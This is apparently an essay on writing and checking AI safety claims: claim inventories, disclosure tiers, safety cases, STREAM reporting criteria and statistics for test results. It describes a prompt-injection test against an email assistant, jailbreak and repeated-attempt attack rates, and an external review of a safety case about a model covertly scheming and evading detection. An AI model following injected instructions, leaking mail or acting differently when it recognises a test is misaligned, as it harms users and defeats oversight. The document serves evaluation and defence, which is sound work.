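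| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons of mass destruction above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and its rationale, coverage of the test set | Protocol and rationale |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) | Jailbreak prompts, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, checkpoint | Jailbreak prompts and scoring rules |
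| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, graders' qualifications, scoring criteria | A precise method, and any testers from outside the company |

The last column records the researchers' judgement rather than a count, but it is consistent with the Transparency Index's finding that companies describe their evaluations in too little detail for others to repeat them. HarmBench's prompts are public, so the first gap must refer to companies' own prompt sets. The 94% in the same row is a descriptive claim, but it is no longer just a description once someone offers it as a reason to release the model.

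Authors then write a claim inventory, which lists every safety claim in the document. Each entry gives the claim's scope, the materials someone would need to check it, who may see those materials, and any uncertainty from limited access, weak elicitation or later changes to the system. The format is meant to fit with STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full inventory may take several hours. They also want a confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty for every numerical claim.

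Writers who inventory the claims in a 28,000-word system card sentence by sentence will probably find some that nobody meant to make, such as a line in the introduction calling the model "our safest yet".

### The four fields of a scope statement

Each entry in the inventory needs a scope statement with four fields.

The system field identifies what the testers ran. It might be a checkpoint from the middle of training, the checkpoint intended for launch, a version with its refusals relaxed so that testers can see what it can do, a stand-in for the product, or the product itself. This choice determines what readers can conclude. If a version with relaxed refusals fails at a dangerous task despite good elicitation, the launched version probably cannot do it either. But the same test does not measure how often the launched version refuses.

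The environment field records whether the test ran offline, in live use, or in a protected copy of the live setting. An offline test with short, clean prompts leaves out hours-long conversations and users' own documents.

The components field lists what surrounded the model, such as the elicitation method, monitoring, output filters and any staff who step in when something goes wrong. If a filter was on, the result applies to the model and filter together, and a customer who gets the model without the filter cannot rely on that result. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, an online essay, distinguishes "the model refused the prompt" from "the surrounding safety system blocked the output", which are different claims even if the user sees the same blank result.

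The uncertainty field covers differences between the test and real use, the judge model's error rate, and the possibility that the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Under the proposal, a claim counts as "scope-limited" if its scope statement is missing or vague, however much evidence is released with it.

These fields leave out some things a claim needs. For example, Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. When Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they first had to work out what it claimed. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition: a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths,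 or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails. The argument applied to "internal deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not specify what observed behaviour would invalidate the conclusion.

A scope statement would have answered the questions about the system and its surroundings. The claim itself has to include the definition of harm, the expiry date and the decision it supports. The decision is needed because the reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. They still praised the argument as unusually explicit for the field, which suggests that vaguer claims would fare worse.

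### Shrinking a claim to fit the evidence

Some test materials are dangerous to publish. For example, a set of prompts that reliably extracts weapons advice is useful to terrorists as well as safety researchers. The proposal therefore has three disclosure tiers, and the tier limits how strong a claim can be.

Public disclosure is the default. Authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model identifiers that others need to rerun the test, and the claim can then count fully as evidence. Under controlled disclosure, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the materials, while the public gets a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for any redactions and a statement from the reviewers. The claim can still be strong, but it must be qualified. Restricted disclosure is for materials that even confidential reviewers cannot see, such as a working test setup for weapons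 assistance. Authors may mention the result as context, but not to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim, which means reducing the conclusion to what the accessible evidence can support. A restricted result may still be true. The company may have excellent private evidence, but outsiders have no good way to distinguish it from poor evidence.

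Evidence may be unavailable because a company keeps it secret or because it failed to keep the records. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes reporting, next to each result, how fully someone could reconstruct each part of the record behind it. No one can reconstruct the claim more fully than the least complete part allows. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly proposes that institutions using AI rely on a claim only as far as its evidence warrants.

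The tiers can mislead readers who take them for grades of test quality. A company qualifies for the public tier by publishing its test materials, even if its test is much weaker than a confidential one conducted by skilled attackers.

The researchers illustrate the method with a sample inventory for an imaginary model called Frontier-7B. The main claim, under controlled disclosure, is that the model stays below a weapons-assistance threshold on 2,400 private prompts. A supporting claim, under public disclosure, concerns refusals on a public benchmark. A third claim is that 90 days of monitoring passed without a serious incident, which the researchers label as context only.

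The sample also contains mistakes that an inventory should help catch. In the supporting claim, training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is a rise of 23 percentage points. The imaginary paper's title attributes bringing the model below the threshold to refusal training, but according to the scope statement, testers had relaxed the refusals. If the model stayed below the threshold in that state, it more likely lacked the ability, and the test provides no evidence that the training was responsible. The scope statement also lists the judge model's error rate as "not estimated", while the imaginary review panel cites about 8% disagreement with human graders on a sample of 200 prompts. Filling in the fields made these conflicts visible, but someone still had to compare the fields with the claim.

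### How safety cases word their claims

The DeepMind argument was a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues recount. A safety case assesses one system, but Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a developer could also use one to explain how it followed its company-wide framework.

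A safety case divides a top-level claim into smaller claims until each is small enough for evidence to support. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and classified the forms these claims take. A single claim often combines several of their categories.

An absolute claim is a claim that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose, such as summarising documents in approved offices. It can serve as a heading for smaller claims, but attaching test results directly to it is a mistake. Feakins and colleagues found a published template that placed evidence under the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with no argument linking the two, although no finite set of tests could show that there is no risk.

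A marginal claim is comparative, for example that a new version is at least as safe as the last one on certain tests. This is often the easiest claim to support, because nobody has to say how much danger is acceptable. But it shows that the new system is safe only if the older one was, and Lee and colleagues found that authors frequently fail to establish this. Small losses can also accumulate. If each release may be one percentage point worse and still count as "no worse", ten releases can lose ten points. The comparison must also measure the same thing in both systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, caution that using the same procedure on both does not guarantee this.

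Context-based and constrained claims hold only within stated limits. Lee and colleagues treat the two together because the users, data and tools around an AI system are both its context and its limits. Their example is a claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. Anyone making this claim needs evidence that something enforces those limits. A variant is the claim that the system will stop or hand over to a person when it leaves its tested range, which also requires evidence that the system can detect when this happens.

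Capability-limited claims depend on something the system cannot or will not do. The limit may be external to the model, as when an assistant has no internet connection, or internal, as when the model is trained to refuse requests. If a separate filter blocks requests instead, the limit is external, and the claim does not hold for anyone who can remove the filter.

Such a claim also assumes that harm requires the missing ability. DeepMind's case assumed that a misaligned model would need both awareness of its situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Barrett and colleagues countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Privileged access to many computers and a failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause the outage without any stealth.

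A threshold-based claim compares a measured or estimated risk with a limit. Lee and colleagues list it as a type of claim but treat it mainly as a type of argument. In one of their examples, a system is acceptable because it scores 0.18, below the organisation's limit of 0.25. A reader needs to know what actual harm a score of 0.25 corresponds to, and whether the organisation chose the limit before seeing the result.

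Some developers now want safety cases to cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls those an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as the ones in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes different safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and protections against misuse and misalignment at scale after public release. Users and surroundings change between stages, so a claim written for staff use should not automatically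 carry over to public release.

Feakins and colleagues have a deeper worry about how AI developers use safety cases. In aviation, the argument for safety rests on decisions made throughout design and manufacture, including test flights as one part of the evidence. AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues fear "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that staff complete to approve a decision already taken. Careful wording cannot prevent that, although a precise claim is harder to approve without scrutiny than a vague one.

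### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads customers' email and can reply to it or forward it. The draft system card says, "Our email assistant is safe." The company has tested only for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email and the assistant obeys them. Testers planted a secret code word in dummy mailboxes and sent 1,200 attack emails. The assistant sent the code word to the attacker in 18 cases.

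The company can build its claim from that test one condition at a time.

| Condition added | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The danger is leaking mail to attackers who hide instructions in emails | Wrong summaries, deleted messages, misuse by the customer's own staff |
| The assistant leaked in 18 of 1,200 attacks (1.5%, 95% confidence interval about 0.9% to 2.4%) | Any suggestion that leaks never happen |
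| The company wrote all the attacks in English before the test began | Other languages, and attackers who learn from failed attempts |
| Testers used the 4 May snapshot with version 12 of the standing instructions | Later snapshots, edited instructions, other products with the same model |
| The test ran offline in mailboxes of about 50 messages | Live accounts with years of mail and attachments |
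| The outgoing-mail filter was on and human approval was off | Customers who switch off the filter, and any conclusion about the model alone |
| A leak counted only if the code word appeared | Leaks in which the assistant paraphrased a private message |

The developer can now write: "In an offline test, the 4 May snapshot of our email assistant leaked a planted code word in 18 of 1,200 English-language injection attacks (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.4%). The outgoing-mail filter was on, and no person approved messages. We did not test attachments, other languages or attackers who adapt, and our count misses paraphrased leaks."

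That claim is still only descriptive, but a customer can use it. A law firm that receives 200 such attacks a month should expect about three leaks a month, if its attackers are no better than the testers. Few law firms would call that safe. Readers couldn't see this problem in the original sentence, and the company now has to fix the assistant or narrow its use.

Suppose the company removes the assistant's permission to send anything, so that it can only save drafts. The company could make a normative claim: "We judge the drafts-only version acceptable for general office mail, because it cannot send or forward messages. Our head of security accepts the remaining risk that someone sends a harmful draft without reading it. This judgement lapses if the model, instructions or permissions change, and on 4 November at the latest." As evidence for this constrained, capability-limited claim, the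 1,200 attacks matter less than an inspection showing that the permission is gone. The company might also encode the conditions as machine-readable deployment rules.

The inventory would list the attack emails under controlled disclosure, because publishing them would help attackers. Complaint records from customers' accounts might be too private to show anyone, so the company could mention them only as context.

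A writer could list conditions for pages. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* suggests a deletion test for deciding which ones matter. A condition matters if removing it could lead a reasonable reader to a different conclusion about the system's abilities, its risks or its fitness for a use. By this test, the state of the mail filter clearly matters, while the brand of the test server almost certainly does not.

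### Objections

The obvious objection is that the most important safety tests are often the most dangerous to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that confidential review already works for patient records, classified research and newly discovered software flaws. That is a good answer where reviewers can get access. Where they cannot, developers may not use the result to justify a release under the rule, but they can still release the system. Current practice falls well short, as their own example shows. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and outside bodies also evaluated the model, but key passages of the risk report were redacted and third parties could not reproduce the safety-relevant results.

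Companies might also stop submitting safety papers to the conference. The researchers reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that a company's inability to meet even controlled disclosure "is information about the claim", but they offer no evidence about how companies would respond. This remains a valid objection to their choice of venue, because developers publish system cards on their own websites, where no conference reviewer can demand a revision. It is a weaker objection to the inventory and scope statement, which a regulator or a large customer could demand just as well.

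Authors could exploit the disclosure tiers. They would gain little from restricted disclosure, since it weakens their claim. Controlled disclosure is more tempting because it keeps the claim fairly strong while avoiding public scrutiny. Under the proposal, reviewers may question the choice of tier, and a bad-faith claim of secrecy can lead to rejection. But in the first year there would be no confidential panel, and ordinary reviewers would mainly check that the inventory is present and coherent. More subtly, authors could print an impressive score and let readers draw the normative conclusion themselves. The rule covering any test of the listed dangerous abilities prevents this only for those tests.

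The concern about reviewer capture is harder to answer, because few people can judge a test for weapons assistance and many of them have worked with the companies concerned. The main text of the proposal limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, who would serve three-year terms and withdraw from cases involving recent collaborators. Its appendix also admits researchers from independent evaluation organisations and lets industry researchers advise without voting. The looser rule is probably more realistic, but it brings back some of the conflicts of interest the stricter rule was meant to remove.

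The panel may also be too small for its task. The pilot would take at most five papers a year, with 40 to 60 hours of panel time for each. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months, or more than 600 hours, on one round of reviewing a single safety case, mostly without help from the developer. Reviewing a safety case is a bigger job than checking one paper's claims, and better access would have saved them some time. Even so, a tenfold difference suggests that the panel would check less deeply than readers might assume from its published statements.

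The strongest remaining objection is that a claim can become too narrow to be useful. Each condition in the email example made the claim easier to defend but less applicable to the customer's real mailbox. A developer could publish 50 well-scoped claims about offline tests and none about the product. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a scope statement makes the uncertainty about real use traceable, which is necessary for reducing it. That is true, but a scope statement does not oblige anyone to reduce that uncertainty.

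DeepMind's safety case shows how large a gap can remain between the claim the tests support and the claim the argument needs. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. The argument needed the claim that the model lacked such stealth in deployment, which they judged the tests supported only weakly. Narrowing the wording to the first claim would have made the safety case more accurate, but it would not have made the company's employees safer.

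Developers can partly fix this by starting the inventory from the intended uses. For each use the card recommends, they write the claim a user would need and record the evidence that bears on it, or "not tested" if there is none. This makes the step from test to real use a separate claim with its own evidence. For example, an email company that recommends its assistant to hospitals but has never tested it on medical mail would have to say so beside the recommendation.

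## Describing the tests behind a claim

A developer that has tested a model still has to describe the test. If a card reports only that the model scored 59% on a virology benchmark, readers can't tell what the questions were, whether the model refused some of them, or how well a virologist would have done.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what such a description should contain. STREAM is short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, and it sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they think others could fairly easily extend the standard to areas such as cybersecurity.

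| Category | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability tested and who might misuse it; which scores would show that the model has or lacks it; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and with what agreement |
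| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards and attempts to get round them; prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | Who the human comparison group were, how they scored and under what conditions; or why there is no such group and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; results that would have changed it; likely near-term improvement; time staff had to consider the results; disagreements |

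A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. Graders count only what is in the report, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. The grades measure only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a worthless test if the report described it well enough for readers to see that it was worthless.

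### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard, which all three had helped write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out before the standard did. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests independently, but only one made the first pass through the Gemini report. All three then settled disagreements and invited comments from the companies' safety teams.

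Some criteria are alternatives, since a developer that used human graders has no judge model to describe. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23 criteria. Sixteen of these were each met at least partly by at least one report for some test, and eight of the 16 were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly.

Those totals combine the best passages from all three reports, and the descriptions of individual tests were much less complete. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so most others were probably worse.

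The seven unmet criteria included sample questions, full elicitation details, and results that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Later documents may have filled some of these gaps. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025) lists an elicitation set-up, human baselines and score thresholds for the biology tests in one system card. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic score about 80% on Mamirov and colleagues' transparency scale, but that scale covers disclosure in general and doesn't show whether anyone could assess a particular test.

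### What the test measures

A test's relevance to a safety claim depends on a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, how, and with what help from AI. If a developer worries about novices who can find instructions but lack laboratory skills, questions about why an experiment failed are much more relevant than questions about textbook facts. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to begin with the test's intent and context of use. Without that information, readers may find a low score reassuring even though the test had little to do with the danger.

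Developers should also state which scores would count as evidence, preferably before they run the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores lower very probably lacks expert troubleshooting skill, but one that scores higher may or may not have it, because the test is too easy. If a developer reports the score without this reasoning, readers have to guess whether 65% is alarming. Many tests can no longer rule anything out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models have approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

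A sample question helps most when the test is private. The Opus 4 report included results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but no sample question, so Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning.

### How a change of format can hide a gain

Readers also need to know the answer format, because it can change the result of a comparison. OpenAI tested o3 on virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The model had to pick one answer from a list. It scored 59%, the same as OpenAI's earlier model o1, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology.

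SecureBio later published a harder recommended format, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The easier format could hide that gain. On a question with five statements, the older model might recognise one as right but be unsure about the rest, while the newer model can judge all five. Both would get the point if they had to pick only one answer, but only the newer model would if they had to pick out all the true statements. The harder format also lowers the chance that a blind guess is correct, from 20% (one answer in five) to about 3% (one of the 31 ways to select at least one statement).

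Format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* did disclose the "single select multiple choice setting", and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation at the time. But OpenAI did not warn that the easier format might fail to separate strong models. It was more careful with ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faulty laboratory procedures. For that test, it explained that it had replaced multiple choice with short written answers, which made the test harder.

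If developers left out the format altogether, readers could easily misread the published scores.

| Virology score | Model | Questions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | o3, and also o1 | Early version, 350 questions | Pick one answer |
| 44% and 35% | o3 and o1 | Later version | Select all correct statements |
| 52.0% | GPT-5.5 before release, April 2026 | 322 questions, some with images | Select all correct statements |
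| 52% | Beam, November 2026 | 107 text-only questions from a July 2026 version | Select all correct statements |

In the same format, the virology score of OpenAI's models rose from 44% to 52% in a year. Comparing o3's 59% with GPT-5.5's 52% would wrongly suggest a decline, because those scores come from different formats. GPT-5.5 and Beam both scored 52%, but this doesn't show that they are equally good, because they answered different questions.

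The Beam result comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the test in much more detail than the 2025 reports did. Reflection AI gives the test's release date and explains that it left out 172 questions because they need images, ran the test three times, and gave no partial credit. It also reports that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the software treat clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring. Otherwise, the formatting error would have counted as a lack of biology knowledge.

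STREAM includes similar questions about grading. OpenAI used one of its own earlier models to grade long written answers about biological threats and checked the model's grades against a biosecurity expert's, but did not publish how often the two agreed. Readers need that figure to estimate the grader's error, especially since model graders can be biased towards answers from their own model family.

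### What the model was allowed to do

A low score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge being tested, that it refused to answer, or that the testers did too little to draw the answers out. In SecureBio's pre-release test of GPT-5.5 on questions about dangerous human pathogens, the model scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but scored higher on the ones it answered. If graders had counted refusals as wrong, Opus 4 would have scored below 10%, and readers who didn't know the refusal rate would have thought it had almost no knowledge of pathogens.

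Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong on the virology test and did not report them separately, so readers cannot tell whether refusals lowered Beam's score of 52%. This matters more for a model with public weights, because users can retrain it to stop refusing.

Testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, with its refusals relaxed, does not always show the most the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two tests with safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training had damaged the helpful-only version's abilities. They recommend testing both versions and labelling each result by version.

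The number of attempts can matter as much as the safeguards. A model that solves a task on 10% of tries has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent tries (1 − 0.9¹²). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that one developer reported success within 12 attempts on hacking challenges, often used a single attempt on self-improvement tests, and took the consensus of 32 answers on biology questions. Each choice may be reasonable, but readers who see only the percentages cannot compare them.

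Ordinary capability tests have the same problem. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) found that developers often don't report the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the metric or the prompting method. They propose a short card listing all three beside each score, which would suit a small developer better than 28 criteria.

### Choosing which scores to report

Average scores describe typical behaviour, but a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm, so McCaslin and colleagues expect readers to need the best score too. In their invented example, a model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run. With extra software to guide it, more computing time and the best of five answers, its average rises to 63.7%. A developer could truthfully publish either average, but it is harder to choose the more convenient one when they report the results under both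 conditions, with the number of runs and a confidence interval.

### Human baselines

The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether it was near expert level. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, a much more worrying result than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini model.

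However, the added virology comparison is unfair to the experts. Their score came from the format that requires selecting every correct statement, while Gemini only had to pick one answer. OpenAI's card, published two months before Gemini's, gave an average human score of 40% in the easier format, which would have been a closer comparison.

A human baseline also needs a description of the people who took the test. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI reported testing 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%. A helpful-only o3 with web browsing scored between the two, so OpenAI could have truthfully described it as either above or below expert level. For the virology test, the card's account of the results includes only the 40% figure, not who the people were or how much time they had.

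The experts' time, tools and pay matter because bored or rushed experts score badly, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Developers should also disclose whether people and models answered the same questions. SecureBio cautions that its experts often answered only some of the questions. On its test of rare biological knowledge, the only expert who outscored GPT-5.5 answered only two.

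Reflection AI's trial with human participants shows how a missing baseline can undermine a conclusion. Ten novices used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory task. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The zeros are some evidence for that, but one Kimi user scored 56, and because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether that person would have done as well with a search engine.

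### From results to a conclusion

OpenAI judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold for biological risk but was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that OpenAI did not explain how it reached this judgment or what results would have changed it. The essay treats o3's scores as matching or beating experts, whereas OpenAI emphasised that they fell short of the experts' consensus on two tests. Both readings are defensible because OpenAI did not say which comparison mattered.

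McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating, and to register these criteria in advance with a credible outside body. For example, a company might commit to raising the rating if any three of five listed results occurred. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, and suggest a non-binding list of such results. This list would still let readers notice when a company explained away a result it had earlier called serious.

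The remaining criteria concern the decision. A developer should estimate how much tools and prompting could improve the model within three to six months, because users keep finding improvements after release. It should state how long its safety staff had to consider the results, since press reports describe past releases in which they had only days or even hours. It should also summarise any serious disagreement among the safety staff, to help readers judge how close the decision was.

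### Withholding dangerous details

Developers can often remove the dangerous part of a test description and publish the rest. McCaslin and colleagues' sample question hides the pathogen and the technical steps but shows the kind of task, the approximate length of the hidden passages and the question's difficulty relative to the others. Publishing one question also carries little risk that future models will learn the whole test from their training data.

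When redaction would remove too much, STREAM accepts an outside attestation. The developer gives the missing details to an independent party, such as a national AI safety institute, says so in the report, and includes that party's statement about the details. The report then loses no marks for the omission.

The attestation has to cover the specific details the company withheld. Readers learn almost nothing from "We worked closely with outside experts." A useful attestation might read: "We read all 40 withheld prompts and the test logs. The attempts to bypass refusals followed good current practice. We did not rerun the test." Readers would then know that someone had checked how well the elicitation was done, and that nobody outside the company had confirmed the score.

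Readers also need to know the conditions under which outside evaluators worked. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard record of an outside evaluation's context, including its assumptions and limitations. SecureBio reported much of this information for its evaluation of GPT-5.5. It had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters off. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models. SecureBio did not systematically test whether attackers could bypass the safeguards.

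SecureBio's outside test provides separate evidence about GPT-5.5, but it does not confirm anything OpenAI left out of its own test descriptions. A developer that wants credit for a redacted test needs an attestation from someone who has read the redacted material.

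## Working out how much a test result supports

Suppose a developer runs 2,400 harmful prompts, as many as in Vishwarupe and colleagues' imaginary inventory, and the model gives no dangerous answer. The observed failure rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher because 2,400 prompts can miss a rare failure by chance. Readers can calculate how high it might be.

### A perfect score

If the model fails on a fraction p of such prompts, it passes one chosen at random with probability 1 − p and passes all of n chosen independently with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small.

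For n = 2,400, the bound is about 0.125%. If users send 10 million requests like those in the test, the perfect score is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 12,500 dangerous answers. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that live requests resemble the test prompts, but most live requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 10 million requests include 10,000 harmful ones, and the upper bound is about 12 dangerous answers. The true number could be much higher if real attackers write better prompts than the testers did, and the formula provides no way to detect this.

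The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers made their 2,400 prompts by rewording 40 originals 60 times each. If the model responds the same way to every version of an original, the test has only 40 independent trials, and the bound rises to 7.2%. A card should therefore give the number of distinct originals and explain how the testers chose them. Readers can then recalculate the bound, but they still have to judge how closely the prompts match real attacks.

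### Choosing the total

When a test finds failures, the percentage depends on which total the developer divides by. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives the counts, so readers can compare the percentages. Testers wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, then checked whether filters on the prompt or the image would have blocked the results. They tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools to improve the image.

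| | Standard | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images among them | 685 | 464 |
| Forbidden images that both filters missed | 27 | 58 |
| Misses as a share of forbidden images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Misses as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The filters missed about three times as large a share of the forbidden images in thinking mode as in the other mode, yet the two modes look equally safe in the last row, and the card gives "safe output" rates of 99.1% and 99.2%. OpenAI explains that the thinking model turns many bad requests into harmless pictures, so fewer forbidden images reach the filters. The last row shows how often an attack gets through, but anyone planning to use the same filters with a different model needs the row above it.

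The card states that the rates do not describe ordinary traffic because every prompt was an attack. It also reports that testers reran the same prompts in thinking mode because the first run produced few forbidden images. The 6,944 images came from 3,112 prompts, so a confidence interval that treats the images as independent trials will be too narrow.

For another test, the card does not give the rates readers need to do any of these calculations. OpenAI used 772 images that could help someone make dangerous biological substances to test a filter for such images, and reports only that the filter performed comparably to its text filters.

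### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a success rate of 0.1% per try, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 63%.

In the standard mode of Images 2.0, 27 of 3,112 attacks (0.87%) got through. An attacker drawing on the same mix of prompts would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one forbidden image in 100 tries, if OpenAI did not close the account first. The perfect score on 2,400 prompts does not rule out failures either. If the true failure rate were at the upper bound of 0.125%, an attacker would have about a 71% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries.

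An average success rate is not enough to predict the effect of repeating prompts. For example, a set of 100 prompts might succeed 20% of the time on average. If each prompt works on one try in five, an attacker who sends each one 49 times will succeed with practically all of them. If 20 prompts always work and the other 80 never do, the same attacker will succeed with only 20.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* found this effect in an experiment that sent 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings and collected 49 answers to each prompt in each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% in most settings. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings made the answers more random, because many prompts went from almost never working to working occasionally.

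A developer should therefore report how often attacks succeed within a stated number of tries, preferably for each prompt, as well as the average success rate for one try. It remains uncertain how persistent real attackers are and whether monitoring will stop them before they succeed.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

A judge model makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. The observed failure rate mixes correct flags with false ones:

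observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge model flags 2% of answers as harmful. People check a sample of its judgments and find that it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The true rate of harmful answers is then (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%, and roughly half the flagged answers are harmless.

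This correction is unreliable when failures are rare. If the 1% false-positive rate came from two mistakes in 200 harmless answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. At the low end, the corrected failure rate is 1.9%. Once the false-positive rate passes 2%, the formula gives a negative number, so the inputs must be inconsistent. A card that reports a judge model's error rates should therefore also report how many answers people checked.

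The developer should check the judge separately on each system it grades. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two systems both fail on 50% of prompts, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It nevertheless reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. Those figures imply that the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe answers on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second. The correction recovers the true rate for both:

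- (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50
- (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50

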